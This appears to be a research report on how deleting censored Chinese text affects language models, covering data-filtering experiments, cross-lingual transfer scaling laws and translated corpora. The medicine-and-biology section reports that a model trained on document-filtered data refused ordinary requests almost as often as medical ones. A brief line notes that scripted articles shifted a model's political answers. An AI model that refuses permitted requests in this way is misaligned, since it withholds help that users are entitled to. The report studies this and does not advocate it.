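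Support (τ) was about 0.15 in weak chess models, which had a background loss of 2.8 nats, and about 0.014 in better ones, which had a background loss of 1.85 nats. If full training gives a competence of 0.75 on a position, which is odds of 3, and only 5 per cent of the examples remain, the odds fall to 3 × 0.20/1.15 = 0.52 in the weak models, a competence of about 0.34, and to 3 × 0.064/1.014 = 0.19 in the better ones, a competence of about 0.16.

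| Share of the skill's examples kept | Competence if τ = 0.15 | Competence if τ = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 95% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.04 |

Under this formula, a censor who deletes half of the text written on a subject does modest damage to a model, and the loss becomes severe only when almost all of that text is gone.

The formula holds for each test position separately. Because positions differ in difficulty, the log odds of competence over all positions together shift only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much. If that factor is 0.6, overall competence falls from 0.75 to about 0.51 with τ = 0.15 and to about 0.36 with τ = 0.014.

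With no further fitting, the formula predicted the small chess models' results to within about 0.04 in log odds. It also did well on a 7-billion-parameter web-text model that had lost most of its training signal for country capitals. For six other skills, it was off by 0.26 to 1.7 until the researchers fitted its parameters. Nobody has tested it on political text, so the table shows the likely shape of the loss but not its size.

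### The gap widens, and closing it gets cheaper

The fall in τ means that better models lose more from the same deletion. As τ fell from 0.15 to 0.014, the odds of a legal reply rose fivefold for models trained on all the examples but only 1.5-fold for models trained on none. Models still learn the skill from the rest of the corpus, but more slowly than they would with examples of the skill itself.

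Support also depends on what other data is withheld. When Marosi and Antal also withheld related positions, in which a careless move would expose a king that is not yet in check, support fell by 63 per cent. Random removals cut it by 19 or 33 per cent. A censor who removes both reports of an event and the discussion around it leaves the model less to infer from.

The models learned quickly once the researchers restored the withheld penalties, which weakens the support that the earlier results seemed to give the ceiling claim, at least within the censored subject. The most advanced chess models needed at most 0.10 to 0.78 per cent of the tokens that a new model needs to reach the same level, or 3.1 to 7.5 per cent counting the steps needed to restart training. In a model of molecules that had never been trained to close a ring, two parameter updates raised the probability of the correct symbol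 from 0.0004 to 0.36.

In a control experiment, the researchers also taught the models a false rule, made by scrambling the labels of the moves. A new model learned the false rule about as fast as the true one, but a model that already knew the rest of chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the false rule as the true one. The saving therefore came from the other games preparing the model for the true rule in particular.

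Models needed fewer tokens to recover as they improved. In the 7-billion-parameter web-text models, the researchers restored the capitals at six points in training. At the first three points, neither model recovered within the tokens allowed. At the fourth, the two models needed 15 and 22 per cent of the tokens that a fully trained counterpart had used, and at the last they needed 1.8 and 1.1 per cent.

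Partial deletion takes even less training to repair. Small chess models that had kept 3 per cent of the examples needed a quarter as much later training as models that had kept none. This is relevant to China, where censors rarely remove every trace of a subject from the world's text. A developer who can obtain the missing material needs little of it. The result doesn't help if nobody ever wrote the material down.

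### Models without Chinese documents

Marosi and Antal also filtered astronomy, Chinese and the programming language Rust out of a web corpus. Chinese documents made up only 0.15 per cent of the text. The researchers trained models of 20 million to 300 million parameters on data filtered at various strengths, and scored each model on how often it correctly predicted words that require knowledge of the filtered subject. Then they continued training the models on the full corpus.

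| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without Chinese documents | Accuracy with them | Chinese text needed to close half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 26.7% | 33.0% | 3.0% |
| 60 million | 29.7% | 37.6% | 6.1% |
| 150 million | 32.6% | 40.6% | 6.1% |
| 300 million | 34.1% | 42.7% | more than 5.9% |

The last column gives the text needed to close the gap, as a share of the Chinese text that an unfiltered model had read when it reached the same accuracy. The gap grows with model size, from 6.3 to 8.6 percentage points. The share needed to close it fell with size for chess and capitals, but a similar fall has not been shown for Chinese, where the share does not shrink across these sizes. Models trained without Chinese documents still did fairly well, perhaps because some Chinese characters remained in documents that the filter did not count as Chinese.

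Filtering one of the three subjects (Chinese, astronomy or Rust) hardly affected the other two. The average shift was no more than 0.03 nats in either direction. By comparison, when the researchers cut all three subjects to 3 per cent in a model with 1 billion parameters, the delay was 0.29 nats for Chinese, 0.62 for astronomy and 0.97 for Rust.

This is good evidence against a general loss, but only for small deletions. The three subjects together made up less than 1 per cent of the corpus, while Chinese text probably makes up more than a fifth of Qwen3's. The experiment also removed a whole language, but a censor removes certain subjects within one.

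The Rust result shows how little retraining a model can seem to need when some of the subject has leaked through the filter. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with Rust cut to 3 per cent predicted Rust terms with 52 per cent accuracy, against 76 per cent for the unfiltered model. When training resumed on the full corpus, it closed half the gap with 2.1 per cent of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed. But it had already read about 259,000 tokens of Rust, and counting those, it used 28 per cent as much Rust text as the unfiltered model.

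### Medicine and biology

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed a much larger subject, medicine, from a corpus of educational web pages. In one version they deleted every document that a classifier marked as medical, and in the other they blanked out only the medical words. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

The largest model trained on text with the words blanked out predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent unfiltered model had used about one thirtieth of the computing power. Both losses grew with model size, as expected from the fall in τ. The filtered models scored close to chance on Indian and American medical exam questions, and one model's output described bone cysts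 as "a type of bacteria".

Outside medicine, blanking out medical words made the model slightly worse at biology and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. Its answers to ordinary requests did not get noticeably worse either. In a separate comparison, deleting whole documents hurt performance in biology more than blanking out words did, for the same loss in medicine. This matters for China because its national standard rejects entire sources, a coarser method than either.

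Rathi and Radford found one effect that went well beyond medicine. They trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model that had lost medical words learned this properly, but the one that had lost whole documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. It was still able to answer them, but a user would hardly notice that. Chinese developers probably also filter documents on political subjects and then train the model to avoid those subjects, so someone should repeat this test on a larger model.

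In a larger experiment, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained models of 6.9 billion parameters after removing text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter crudely dropped any document with at least two words from a blocklist, which removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology, and they scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives.

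The researchers found no loss on general tests, which covered 53 academic subjects outside biology, everyday situations, common sense about physical objects, and understanding of long passages. The filtered models read as many tokens as the unfiltered one because the researchers had them read some of the remaining text twice. The experiment therefore separates the effect of missing content from the effect of a smaller corpus. Censorship could cause both, although a smaller corpus probably matters little to a company that trains mostly on English.

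O'Brien and colleagues warn that their filters removed a lot of text and might have changed the models in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were also weak for their size. A frontier model could depend on the deleted text for abilities that a weak model lacks anyway. Published experiments neither show this nor rule it out.

The filtered models could still answer questions on the deleted subject when given the relevant passage, so a censored model with an uncensored search engine should be able to discuss a censored event. Chinese users mostly don't have such a search engine. The researchers also added false biology to the training text, which resembles propaganda more than deletion. This did little to suppress the true knowledge and often increased it. Waight and colleagues, by contrast, shifted a model's political answers with a few thousand scripted articles, so false text seems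 better at changing a model's opinions than at removing its factual knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. If so, deleting accounts of a protest would stop a model from saying when it happened and who died, but the model could still learn to criticise governments from criticism of other countries' governments.

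They also found that their models resisted 300 million tokens of training meant to restore the missing knowledge, which seems to contradict the finding that chess models needed little training to repair. Marosi and Antal point out that this training equalled only 0.055 per cent of the models' pretraining data, while their own Rust model received up to 13 per cent.

### Censors' own tools

These researchers all deleted existing text, but censorship also stops people from writing some text. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested that effect using the kind of AI tool that censors train on examples of dissent to find forbidden posts.

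*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) reports Yang's finding that AI trained to censor became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, and scored them with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think.

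Training on more Weibo posts brought almost no improvement, while training on Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors do not control, brought a clear one. This fits the chess results. Adding more censored text does not change the share of useful examples, but a modest amount of the missing kind makes a real difference. Farrell notes that foreign posts still fill only part of the gap.

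Yang and his co-author Margaret Roberts call this the authoritarian data problem. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), they also use the term for the opposite flow, in which censored text ends up in models that democracies build. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang writes that one reason is the size of Baidu's government-backed encyclopedia, which has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks. For *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts trained word embeddings on both encyclopedias. Word embeddings represent each word as numbers based on the words that appear near it. The two sets of embeddings linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives.

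Yang's experiment cannot show that repression makes AI worse in general, although commentators sometimes cite the authoritarian data problem as proof that it does. His tools had a single task, spotting politically sensitive posts, and repression removes exactly the posts they needed to learn it. The embedding study found a change in how a model represents the meanings of words, but did not test whether the model reasons any worse. Neither study included mathematics, code or any other subject that censors leave alone.

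## How training in one language helps another

English text covers many of the subjects that Chinese censors remove, and English probably made up about three quarters of Qwen3's training corpus. How well a model can use that material when it works in Chinese depends on cross-lingual transfer, the improvement in one language that comes from training on another. If transfer were perfect, a gap in the Chinese text would not matter as long as English text covered the same subjects, whereas without any transfer a model would be only as good in Chinese as its Chinese text allowed. Transfer in real models is partial, and it is much stronger for arithmetic than for facts.

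### Effective data

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, carried out 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained some models on one language, some on two and some on dozens or hundreds. The text came from MADLAD-400, a collection based on Common Crawl that covers more than 400 languages. They then fitted a scaling law that predicts a model's loss, its average prediction penalty on text it has not seen, in one target language:

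L = E + A / N^α + B / D_eff^β

N is the number of parameters, and E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict writing perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the runs. D_eff is the effective data, the amount of target-language text that would help the model as much as its whole mixed corpus does. It is a weighted sum:

D_eff = D_target + c₁·D₁ + c₂·D₂ + c₃·D₃ + c_other·D_other

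D_target is the number of tokens in the target language. D₁, D₂ and D₃ are the numbers of tokens in the three languages that most often accompanied it in the training mixes, and D_other is the number of all remaining tokens. Each c is a transfer coefficient. If the coefficient for English is 0.1, ten English tokens help the model predict Chinese as much as one Chinese token does.

The law also allows for repetition, which matters to a developer who is short of Chinese text and makes the model read it twice. Text counts in full the first time. If a model reads D tokens from a stock of only U different ones, the stock counts as

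U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast the value of rereading fades. If λ were 1, a value chosen here only for illustration, 4 trillion Chinese tokens read twice would count as about 6.5 trillion. Rereading would therefore make up for a good part of a shortage, but it could not supply anything the missing text alone contained.

Longpre and colleagues tested the law on runs they had not used to fit it. They scored it with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A version that counted only target-language text scored −0.75 on the largest models, and adding the other languages raised this to 0.89. On language mixes not used in the fitting, giving the main languages their own coefficients raised the score from 0.66 to 0.82. How well a model predicts the target language therefore depends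 partly on which other languages are in the corpus.

Two other scaling laws are consistent with this. *Exploring Polyglot Harmony* (2025) includes interactions between languages in its law, which had about a tenth of the error of simpler laws for mixes of 2 to 16 languages. The law held for training runs of up to 1 trillion tokens but was unreliable below 25 billion, where the measured transfer had not yet settled. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) found that a single figure for total transfer from all the other languages explained the loss in English, French, German and Korean, in models of up to 1.46 billion parameters.

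### How much English helps Chinese

To compare pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained one model on the target language alone and recorded its loss after 42 billion tokens. They trained another on equal amounts of the target language and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. The bilingual transfer score is

score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (tokens the monolingual model needed)

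Half of the bilingual model's training text is in the second language. If that half had no effect, the model would need twice as many tokens in total to match one trained only on the first language, and the score would be 0. A positive score means the second language helped, and a negative score means it hurt. The researchers measured 80 pairs directly, with models of 2 billion parameters, and estimated the rest of a table of 38 languages from runs that used less compute.

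English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main table, more often than any other language. French came next with 16 and Spanish with 13. But the average score was negative, at −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Taken at face value, −0.39 means that the bilingual model needed 2.39 times as many tokens in total, and about 1.2 times as many in the target language. Longpre and colleagues say that training on English interferes with learning Chinese.

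The interference probably occurred because the models were small. It shrank towards zero as the models grew, while longer training changed it little. A separate experiment with up to 50 languages also suggests that limited model capacity is the cause. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text, which is 32 per cent less text per language. In a model much larger than 2 billion parameters, English may help Chinese a little or have no effect, but nobody has published the coefficient for a frontier model.

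In *Training Bilingual LMs with Data Constraints in the Targeted Language* (2024), Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple trained models of 1.3 billion parameters for languages in which they assumed text was scarce. About 50 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a set of English web pages filtered for educational content, raised scores on German tests as much as 10 billion tokens of ordinary German web text. This corresponds to a coefficient of 0.2, which is a rough upper estimate.

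This figure is probably too high for Chinese, because German is closely related to English and the English text in the comparison was of better quality than the German. When Seto and colleagues replaced ordinary English web text with FineWeb-Edu, scores improved in German, French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish but not in Chinese, Japanese or Korean. Chinese text helped a Japanese model more than English text did, perhaps because the two languages share many written characters.

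In the same study, giving the model more English pages on the subjects of the tests raised scores by about 4 per cent in English and 2 per cent in German. Selecting English pages for style and general quality raised English scores by 3 per cent but German scores by less than 1 per cent. At least between related languages, then, some of the benefit comes from the information in the text.

### Removing part of the Chinese text

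Suppose that a corpus has 8 trillion Chinese tokens and 26 trillion English ones, roughly the estimated mix for Qwen3. If the coefficient for English is 0.05, the effective data for Chinese is

8 + 0.05 × 26 = 9.3 trillion tokens

If censorship removes a fifth of the Chinese text, the total falls to 6.4 + 1.3 = 7.7 trillion, a loss of 17 per cent. The table gives the loss for other cuts and coefficients.

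| Chinese text removed | Share of whole corpus removed | Effective data lost if c = 0 | Effective data lost if c = 0.05 | Effective data lost if c = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| 50% | 11.8% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 30.3% |

Removing Chinese text always reduces the effective data for predicting Chinese by a larger percentage than it reduces the whole corpus, because English text only partly substitutes for Chinese. The same cuts hardly matter for predicting English. Even if each Chinese token were worth 0.2 English tokens, removing half of the Chinese tokens would reduce the effective data for English from 27.6 to 26.8 trillion tokens, or by 3 per cent.

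A cut in effective data raises the model's loss by a much smaller proportion, because the returns to more text diminish. For models trained only on Chinese, Longpre and colleagues fitted E = 1.08, B = e^10.37 and β = 0.46. With 8 trillion tokens, the data term B / D_eff^β is about 0.037. Removing half of the Chinese text adds about 0.014 to the loss if English does not help, and 0.005 if its coefficient is 0.2. Removing 5 per cent adds less than 0.001. With the same constants, making an 8-billion-parameter model about 38 per cent larger would offset the removal of half the Chinese text.

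These figures are only rough estimates of the effect. The largest model in the study had 8 billion parameters, and its Chinese text came to 125 billion tokens, a sixty-fourth of the amount in the example. The constants also depend on how the model was trained. For models trained on 420 languages at once, the fitted β for Chinese is 0.21, and with those constants removing half the text would raise the loss by about 0.07, five times as much. The law also treats all Chinese tokens as interchangeable, but censors delete selectively. As the chess experiments showed, a model can lose one skill almost completely while its average loss barely changes.

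### Mixing tests by Chinese developers

Chinese developers had been testing mixtures of Chinese and English for several years before these laws appeared. *WeLM* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes a Chinese model with 10 billion parameters, built by the AI team of the messaging service WeChat. Its training text was 13 per cent English. To test this choice, the team trained two more models of the same size, one with 1 per cent English and the other with 25 per cent.

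The model with 25 per cent English did best on SuperGLUE, a set of English language tests. On CLUE, a similar set in Chinese, the model with 13 per cent English did best. It beat the model with 1 per cent English, even though that model was trained on more Chinese (99 per cent of its text, compared with 87 per cent). Su and colleagues suggest this is because English words are common in the Chinese test questions. If so, the gain came partly from vocabulary. The 25 per cent model was also worse than the 13 per cent model at translating English news into Chinese, and they thought it had been trained on too little Chinese to write it fluently. There was only one model for each mix, so small differences in score could be due to chance.

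The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence ran a similar test before training its bilingual Aquila2 models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aquila2 Technical Report*, trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on different mixes. Training loss rose with the share of Chinese and was lower with two or three English tokens for every Chinese one. This does not show that English improves a model's Chinese, because the loss was an average over both languages and Chinese tokens may be harder to predict. The constants in *ATLAS* suggest that they are, with a minimum loss of 1.08 for Chinese and 0.67 for English. The academy nevertheless used the result, along with scores on other tests, to set its mix. A ratio of one Chinese token to three English ones is close to the estimate for Qwen3.

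Other developers started from a finished English model. In *Dynamic Data Sampler for Cross-Language Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 2 7B on about 8 billion tokens of Chinese, English, code and texts paired with their translations. Llama 2's original training had used more than a trillion tokens, so the addition was under 1 per cent. On C-Eval, a Chinese test of knowledge across many subjects, the new model scored 43.1, compared with 31.7 for Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. Its score on MMLU, a comparable English test, did not fall.

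A little Chinese text evidently made some of the English model's abilities usable in Chinese. But Li and colleagues also trained the model on Chinese practice questions and answers, some of which may have taught it how to handle similar test questions. In direct comparisons, users preferred its answers to those of leading commercial systems only about 10 per cent of the time.

### Mathematics and culture in Japanese

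The scaling laws and mixing tests mostly measure how well a model predicts text or its average score across a broad set of tests, so they don't show which abilities transfer between languages. Takase and Honda studied this in Japanese, which has many models, good tests of cultural knowledge, and text that no censor has shaped.

Takase and Honda tested the models on language-agnostic and culture-specific benchmarks. The language-agnostic ones were school mathematics problems and difficult multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, both translated from English into Japanese. The culture-specific ones were questions about Japan. Takase and Honda then compared the scores with training computation, which they defined as a model's number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it was trained on.

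Scores on the language-agnostic tests rose with the logarithm of total training compute, whatever language the text was in. Scores on the cultural tests rose with the logarithm of the compute spent on Japanese text. Two of the models illustrate the difference. Sarashina2.2, a Japanese model, is small but was trained on a lot of Japanese text, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is much larger but was trained on little. The first two rows of the table are calculated from Takase and Honda's token estimates.

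| | Sarashina2.2 (3 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Total training cost (Sarashina2.2 = 1) | 1 | about 17 |
| Cost spent on Japanese text (Sarashina2.2 = 1) | 1 | about 0.7 |
| School mathematics in Japanese | 60.4 | 76.0 |
| Academic questions in Japanese | 30.2 | 61.2 |
| Japanese culture: NIILC questions | 52.0 | 26.8 |
| Japanese culture: JAQKET | 68.2 | 49.9 |
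| Japanese culture: part of JMMLU | 81.9 | 84.3 |

Qwen2.5 is far ahead in mathematics and academic subjects, even though the questions are in Japanese. Sarashina2.2 is well ahead on two of the three cultural tests, despite having a tenth of the parameters. The third test uses JMMLU questions, on which almost every model in the comparison scored above 80.

Continued training gave the same result. After a Japanese team trained Llama 3.1 8B on another 210 billion Japanese tokens, its score rose from 27.5 to 65.5 on JAQKET but only from 28.7 to 36.2 on the academic questions. Takase and Honda conclude that English is no shortcut to cultural knowledge. A model that starts from English gains about as much from each unit of Japanese training as one built from scratch.

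Training cost leaves about two fifths of the variation unexplained, with an R² of 0.60 for the language-agnostic tests and 0.57 for the cultural ones. Different companies built the models in different ways, which adds noise. None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The language-agnostic tests are also not fully neutral. They were written in English first, and Takase and Honda point out that the original MMLU has questions on American history and law.

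Qwen3's mathematics results are evidence that skills transfer between languages. On the same school problems, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 95.6 in English, 89.6 in Chinese, 88.8 in Thai and 74.4 in Swahili. Thai and Swahili are among dozens of languages that together made up about 1 per cent of Qwen3's estimated corpus. Qwen3 could not have learned mathematics separately in each of them from so little text, so most of its mathematical ability in Thai and Swahili must have come from training in other languages.

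Some of the remaining gap comes from the language the model reasons in. Qwen3 scored 77.6 on the Japanese problems when the researchers had it reason in Japanese and 87.2 when it reasoned in English. On the Chinese problems it scored 89.6 when reasoning in Chinese and 87.6 in English, so it seems to have read enough Chinese to reason in it as well as it does in English.

### Facts that stay in one language

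Facts may not transfer between languages as easily as arithmetic does. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and changes these numbers as it processes the text, so researchers can check whether the same concept produces similar numbers in different languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) cites mounting evidence from 2024 and 2025 that models do represent concepts in this language-independent way. But the paper also shows, on two recent benchmarks, that leading models still answer the same question less well in some languages than in others.

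The paper separates two possible causes of wrong answers in one language. A model might lack the knowledge in that language and so tend towards a particular wrong answer, or it might have the knowledge but retrieve it less reliably, so that its answers scatter more widely around the right one. Earlier researchers mostly assumed the first cause and overlooked the second. The difference matters for censored subjects because a developer can reduce scatter by asking the model several times and taking the most common answer, but this cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

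To find out whether a fact crosses, researchers need to know how often the model saw it in each language, which is almost impossible with a real corpus. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this by making the facts up. They invented 2,048, including a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles, and inserted documents about them into the pretraining text of bilingual models. A fact appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, in every combination. Afterwards the researchers asked multiple-choice questions in both languages and fitted a straight line:

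accuracy in language A = a + b_A × (times seen in A) + b_B × (times seen in B)

The ratio b_B / b_A is a transfer coefficient for facts. It measures how much seeing a fact in the other language helps the model, relative to seeing it in the language of the question. If it is 100 per cent, it makes no difference which language the model read the fact in.

In a model of 360 million parameters trained on equal amounts of English and Arabic, the ratio was 0.9 per cent, so the model had to see a fact about 110 times in one language to gain as much in the other as it would from seeing the fact there once. The ratio was 1.9 per cent for English and Russian. In a model of 7 billion parameters it was 5.9 per cent, or about 17 documents in one language for each document in the other. Larger models share more, but 5.9 per cent is still close to the 0.05 column in the table of effective data. The bilingual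 models predicted ordinary text slightly better than models trained on only one half of the corpus, so general language ability transferred between languages even though facts barely did.

Gaber and colleagues then looked for the cause by training models on two copies of English. Both copies contained the same kind of text, but every token had a different number in each. Almost no factual knowledge transferred between them. The ratio was −2.6 per cent in the small model and −1.5 per cent in the large one, both effectively zero given the noise. The model learned two sets of token representations with a similar structure but did not connect the matching tokens. Because grammar, culture and data quality were identical, separate tokens alone were enough to prevent the transfer.

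When the researchers forced each pair of matching tokens to share half of their representation, the ratio rose to 82.7 per cent, but it was only 8.6 per cent when the tokens shared a fifth. Longpre and colleagues suspected a similar mechanism when they found that languages with the same script help each other more. This mechanism may also explain why mathematical ability transfers so well between languages. Numerals, formulas and program code look much the same in Chinese and English documents, whereas the words for a company or a protest do not. Neither team tested this explanation for mathematics.

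Standard remedies did little. Mixing English and Arabic words within documents raised the ratio to 2.2 per cent, and training the model to give similar representations to matching passages raised it to 2.5 per cent. Replacing each Arabic word with an English dictionary equivalent, so that both languages used the same tokens, raised it to 12.6 per cent. Developers already use a different remedy on a large scale, which is to translate whole documents.

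Invented companies are a hard test because a model has no other knowledge to connect them to. Oji, Braun and colleagues at Linköping University in Sweden used 500 real facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). They took a model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In some versions of the Persian text, they deleted every sentence that mentioned the subject of a fact, so the model could know the fact only from English.

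This is close to what a thorough censor does. The model then took a strict test in which it had to choose between the right answer and four plausible wrong ones. For the birthplace of an Iranian, for example, all the wrong answers were other large Iranian cities. Under these conditions, a large majority of the facts it had learned in English did not carry over to Persian.

Facts about people and places from the Persian-speaking world hardly transferred at all, because English text mentions them far less often than world-famous ones. Facts about the few that are common in English text transferred at moderate rates. Oji and colleagues conclude that a fact must be mentioned often in English to transfer, but that frequent mention does not guarantee it.

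Deletion had a weaker effect when the researchers removed only the sentences that contained both the subject and the answer, about 0.6 per cent of the Persian text. Enough clues remained for the model to work out some facts from Persian alone. The chess models likewise learned part of a withheld skill from related positions. Oji and colleagues' models had 572 million parameters, so larger ones may carry more facts across languages, as the larger model in the Gaber experiment did.

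A model that fails to recall a fact in Chinese may still have learned it. *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) distinguishes reasoning, which a model learns by generalising, from factual recall, which depends on particular facts in the training text. Its experiments show that prompting a model to think in a different language changes which facts it recalls. A user who asks a Chinese model about a censored event in Chinese might therefore get a worse answer than one who prompts it to think in English, even if the answers themselves are not censored.

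Reading comprehension transfers between languages more easily than remembered facts do. WeLM, whose training text was 87 per cent Chinese, could answer Chinese questions about English passages. After seeing one example, the 10-billion-parameter version scored 36.1 out of 100 with Chinese questions and 31.6 with English ones, on a test where both the passages and the answers were in English. Both scores are low, but the model did no worse with Chinese questions. English search results could therefore help a censored model that answers in Chinese.

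### What English can replace in a censored corpus

Skill in mathematics and general problem-solving transfers between languages well enough that censoring Chinese text should do a model little harm in either. Takase and Honda's results imply that a developer who lost half of an 8-trillion-token Chinese stock could train on 4 trillion more English tokens and keep the same scores, even on mathematics problems in Chinese. Without replacement, total training compute would fall by 12 per cent, which should lower those scores only slightly because they follow the logarithm of compute. Coding skill probably transfers too, since a program is the same whatever language its author speaks, but none of these studies measured it.

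Fluent Chinese and knowledge of Chinese culture depend much more on the amount of Chinese text. Halving that text would halve the cost of training on Chinese. On the same logarithmic scale, that drop is more than five times as large as the 12 per cent fall in total cost. But censors do not delete half of everything written in Chinese. They have little reason to remove recipes, football reports or Tang poetry, so most cultural knowledge should survive, and the damage should be concentrated in politics and recent history.

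Within those subjects, English text makes up for some missing facts much better than others. Foreign newspapers and historians have written a great deal about the killings of June 1989, so a model trained mostly on English should be able to describe what happened, though it may do so less reliably in Chinese. A small-county protest that only local people wrote about is more like Oji and colleagues' rare Persian subjects. If censors deleted the Chinese posts before anyone copied them, there may be no English account for a model to learn from.

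## Translated and synthetic training text

Language models transfer few facts from one language to another, so a developer who wants a model to answer questions accurately in Chinese does best to train it on Chinese documents that contain the answers. Where those documents don't exist, the developer can translate foreign ones or generate new text with a model. Developers now do both on the scale of trillions of tokens.

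### How developers translate a corpus

Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, describe translating English web text into 36 languages. They sampled 155 million human-written documents, about 100 billion tokens, from those with the highest quality scores in Nemotron-CC, a filtered collection of English web pages. To choose a translator, they had one native speaker in each of seven languages rate six systems' translations of the same ten documents. Tower+, a translation model with 72 billion parameters, was rated best in all seven. Because large models are slow, the team also used much smaller ones that translate one sentence at a time, with software to split each document and reassemble it. These small models alone produced 4.8 trillion tokens.

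Developers also filter out bad translations. In *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), a project of the Chinese company Xiaomi and Xiamen University, Shang, Gao and colleagues checked that each sentence was in the right language and that the two halves of each translated pair had similar meanings. For a smaller, higher-quality set, they had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 translate each sentence several times, kept the version with the best automatic score, and discarded the sentence if that score was too low. They used these pairs to train a translation model, but the same checks would work on a pretraining corpus.

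Their own 12-billion-parameter translator, built on Google's open-weight Gemma 3, is nearly as good as the commercial services. On COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, it averaged 87.7 for translation into Chinese, against 88.2 for Google Translate and 88.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. It was further behind on a stricter measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation, scoring 32.4 against Google's 36.1.

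The cost of translation is manageable for a large company. Idahl and colleagues used about 3.1 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips to produce 2.2 trillion tokens with the two Tower+ models. At that rate, producing 1.6 trillion tokens, a fifth of Qwen3's estimated Chinese text, would take about 2.3 million hours and cost roughly $4.5 million, assuming $2 an hour.

The last step is to mix the translations with other text. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft project, extended existing models to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. It combined cleaned native text, translated English educational pages, and untranslated English pages to preserve the models' English. The new models did about 12 per cent better than strong multilingual ones across 12 benchmarks. Fine-tuning and other steps also contributed to that gain, so it does not measure the value of translation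 alone.

### Models trained on translated text

In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 billion tokens of English educational pages into nine languages. They then trained TransWebLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, almost entirely on these translations, using 1.5 trillion tokens that included the English originals. The first column of scores below gives the average score on tests of common sense, elementary science and language understanding. The second gives the score on Global-MMLU, a set of four-option academic questions on which guessing scores 25.

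| Model | Parameters | Nine non-English languages | Academic questions, nine languages including English |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 billion | 43.8 | 25.7 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.3 billion | 40.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 42.3 | 47.3 |
| Gemma | 2.6 billion | 43.8 | 34.3 |

TransWebLLM matched a model twice its size on the general tests, although Llama 3.2 was trained on 9 trillion tokens and Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion. On academic questions it scored no better than guessing. Translation probably wasn't the cause, because it did no better in English, the only language in which its training text was original. After a little further training on multiple-choice questions, code and instructions, its academic score rose to 32.3.

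A small amount of native text made the model much better at each language. Wang and colleagues continued training on about 45 billion tokens of ordinary web text in the ten languages, less than 3 per cent of the total, mixed with an equal amount of translated text. The model's score rose from 65 to 75 on French grammar and vocabulary, and from 49 to 58 on questions about everyday life in Indonesia. The Indonesian questions have two options, so the model trained on translations alone had done no better than chance.

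Idahl and colleagues ran a closer comparison. They trained models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, some on native web text and others on translations. On average across Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations reached the native-text models' final score after 28 billion tokens and finished with a score about 15 per cent higher.

They warn that the whole gain may come from the quality of the English pages, not from translation itself. Many standard tests in these languages are also translated from English, which favours a model that learned from translated English. The choice of translator made almost no difference to the scores, although human raters could easily tell the translations apart. In a small trial with 482 judgements, people found the models trained on native text more fluent in five of six languages.

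Models trained on native text learned more local knowledge than models trained on translated text. They scored higher throughout training on tests of Norwegian idioms and on quiz questions from the national broadcaster. English pages seldom mention Norwegian television or village customs, and translating those pages does not add this information.

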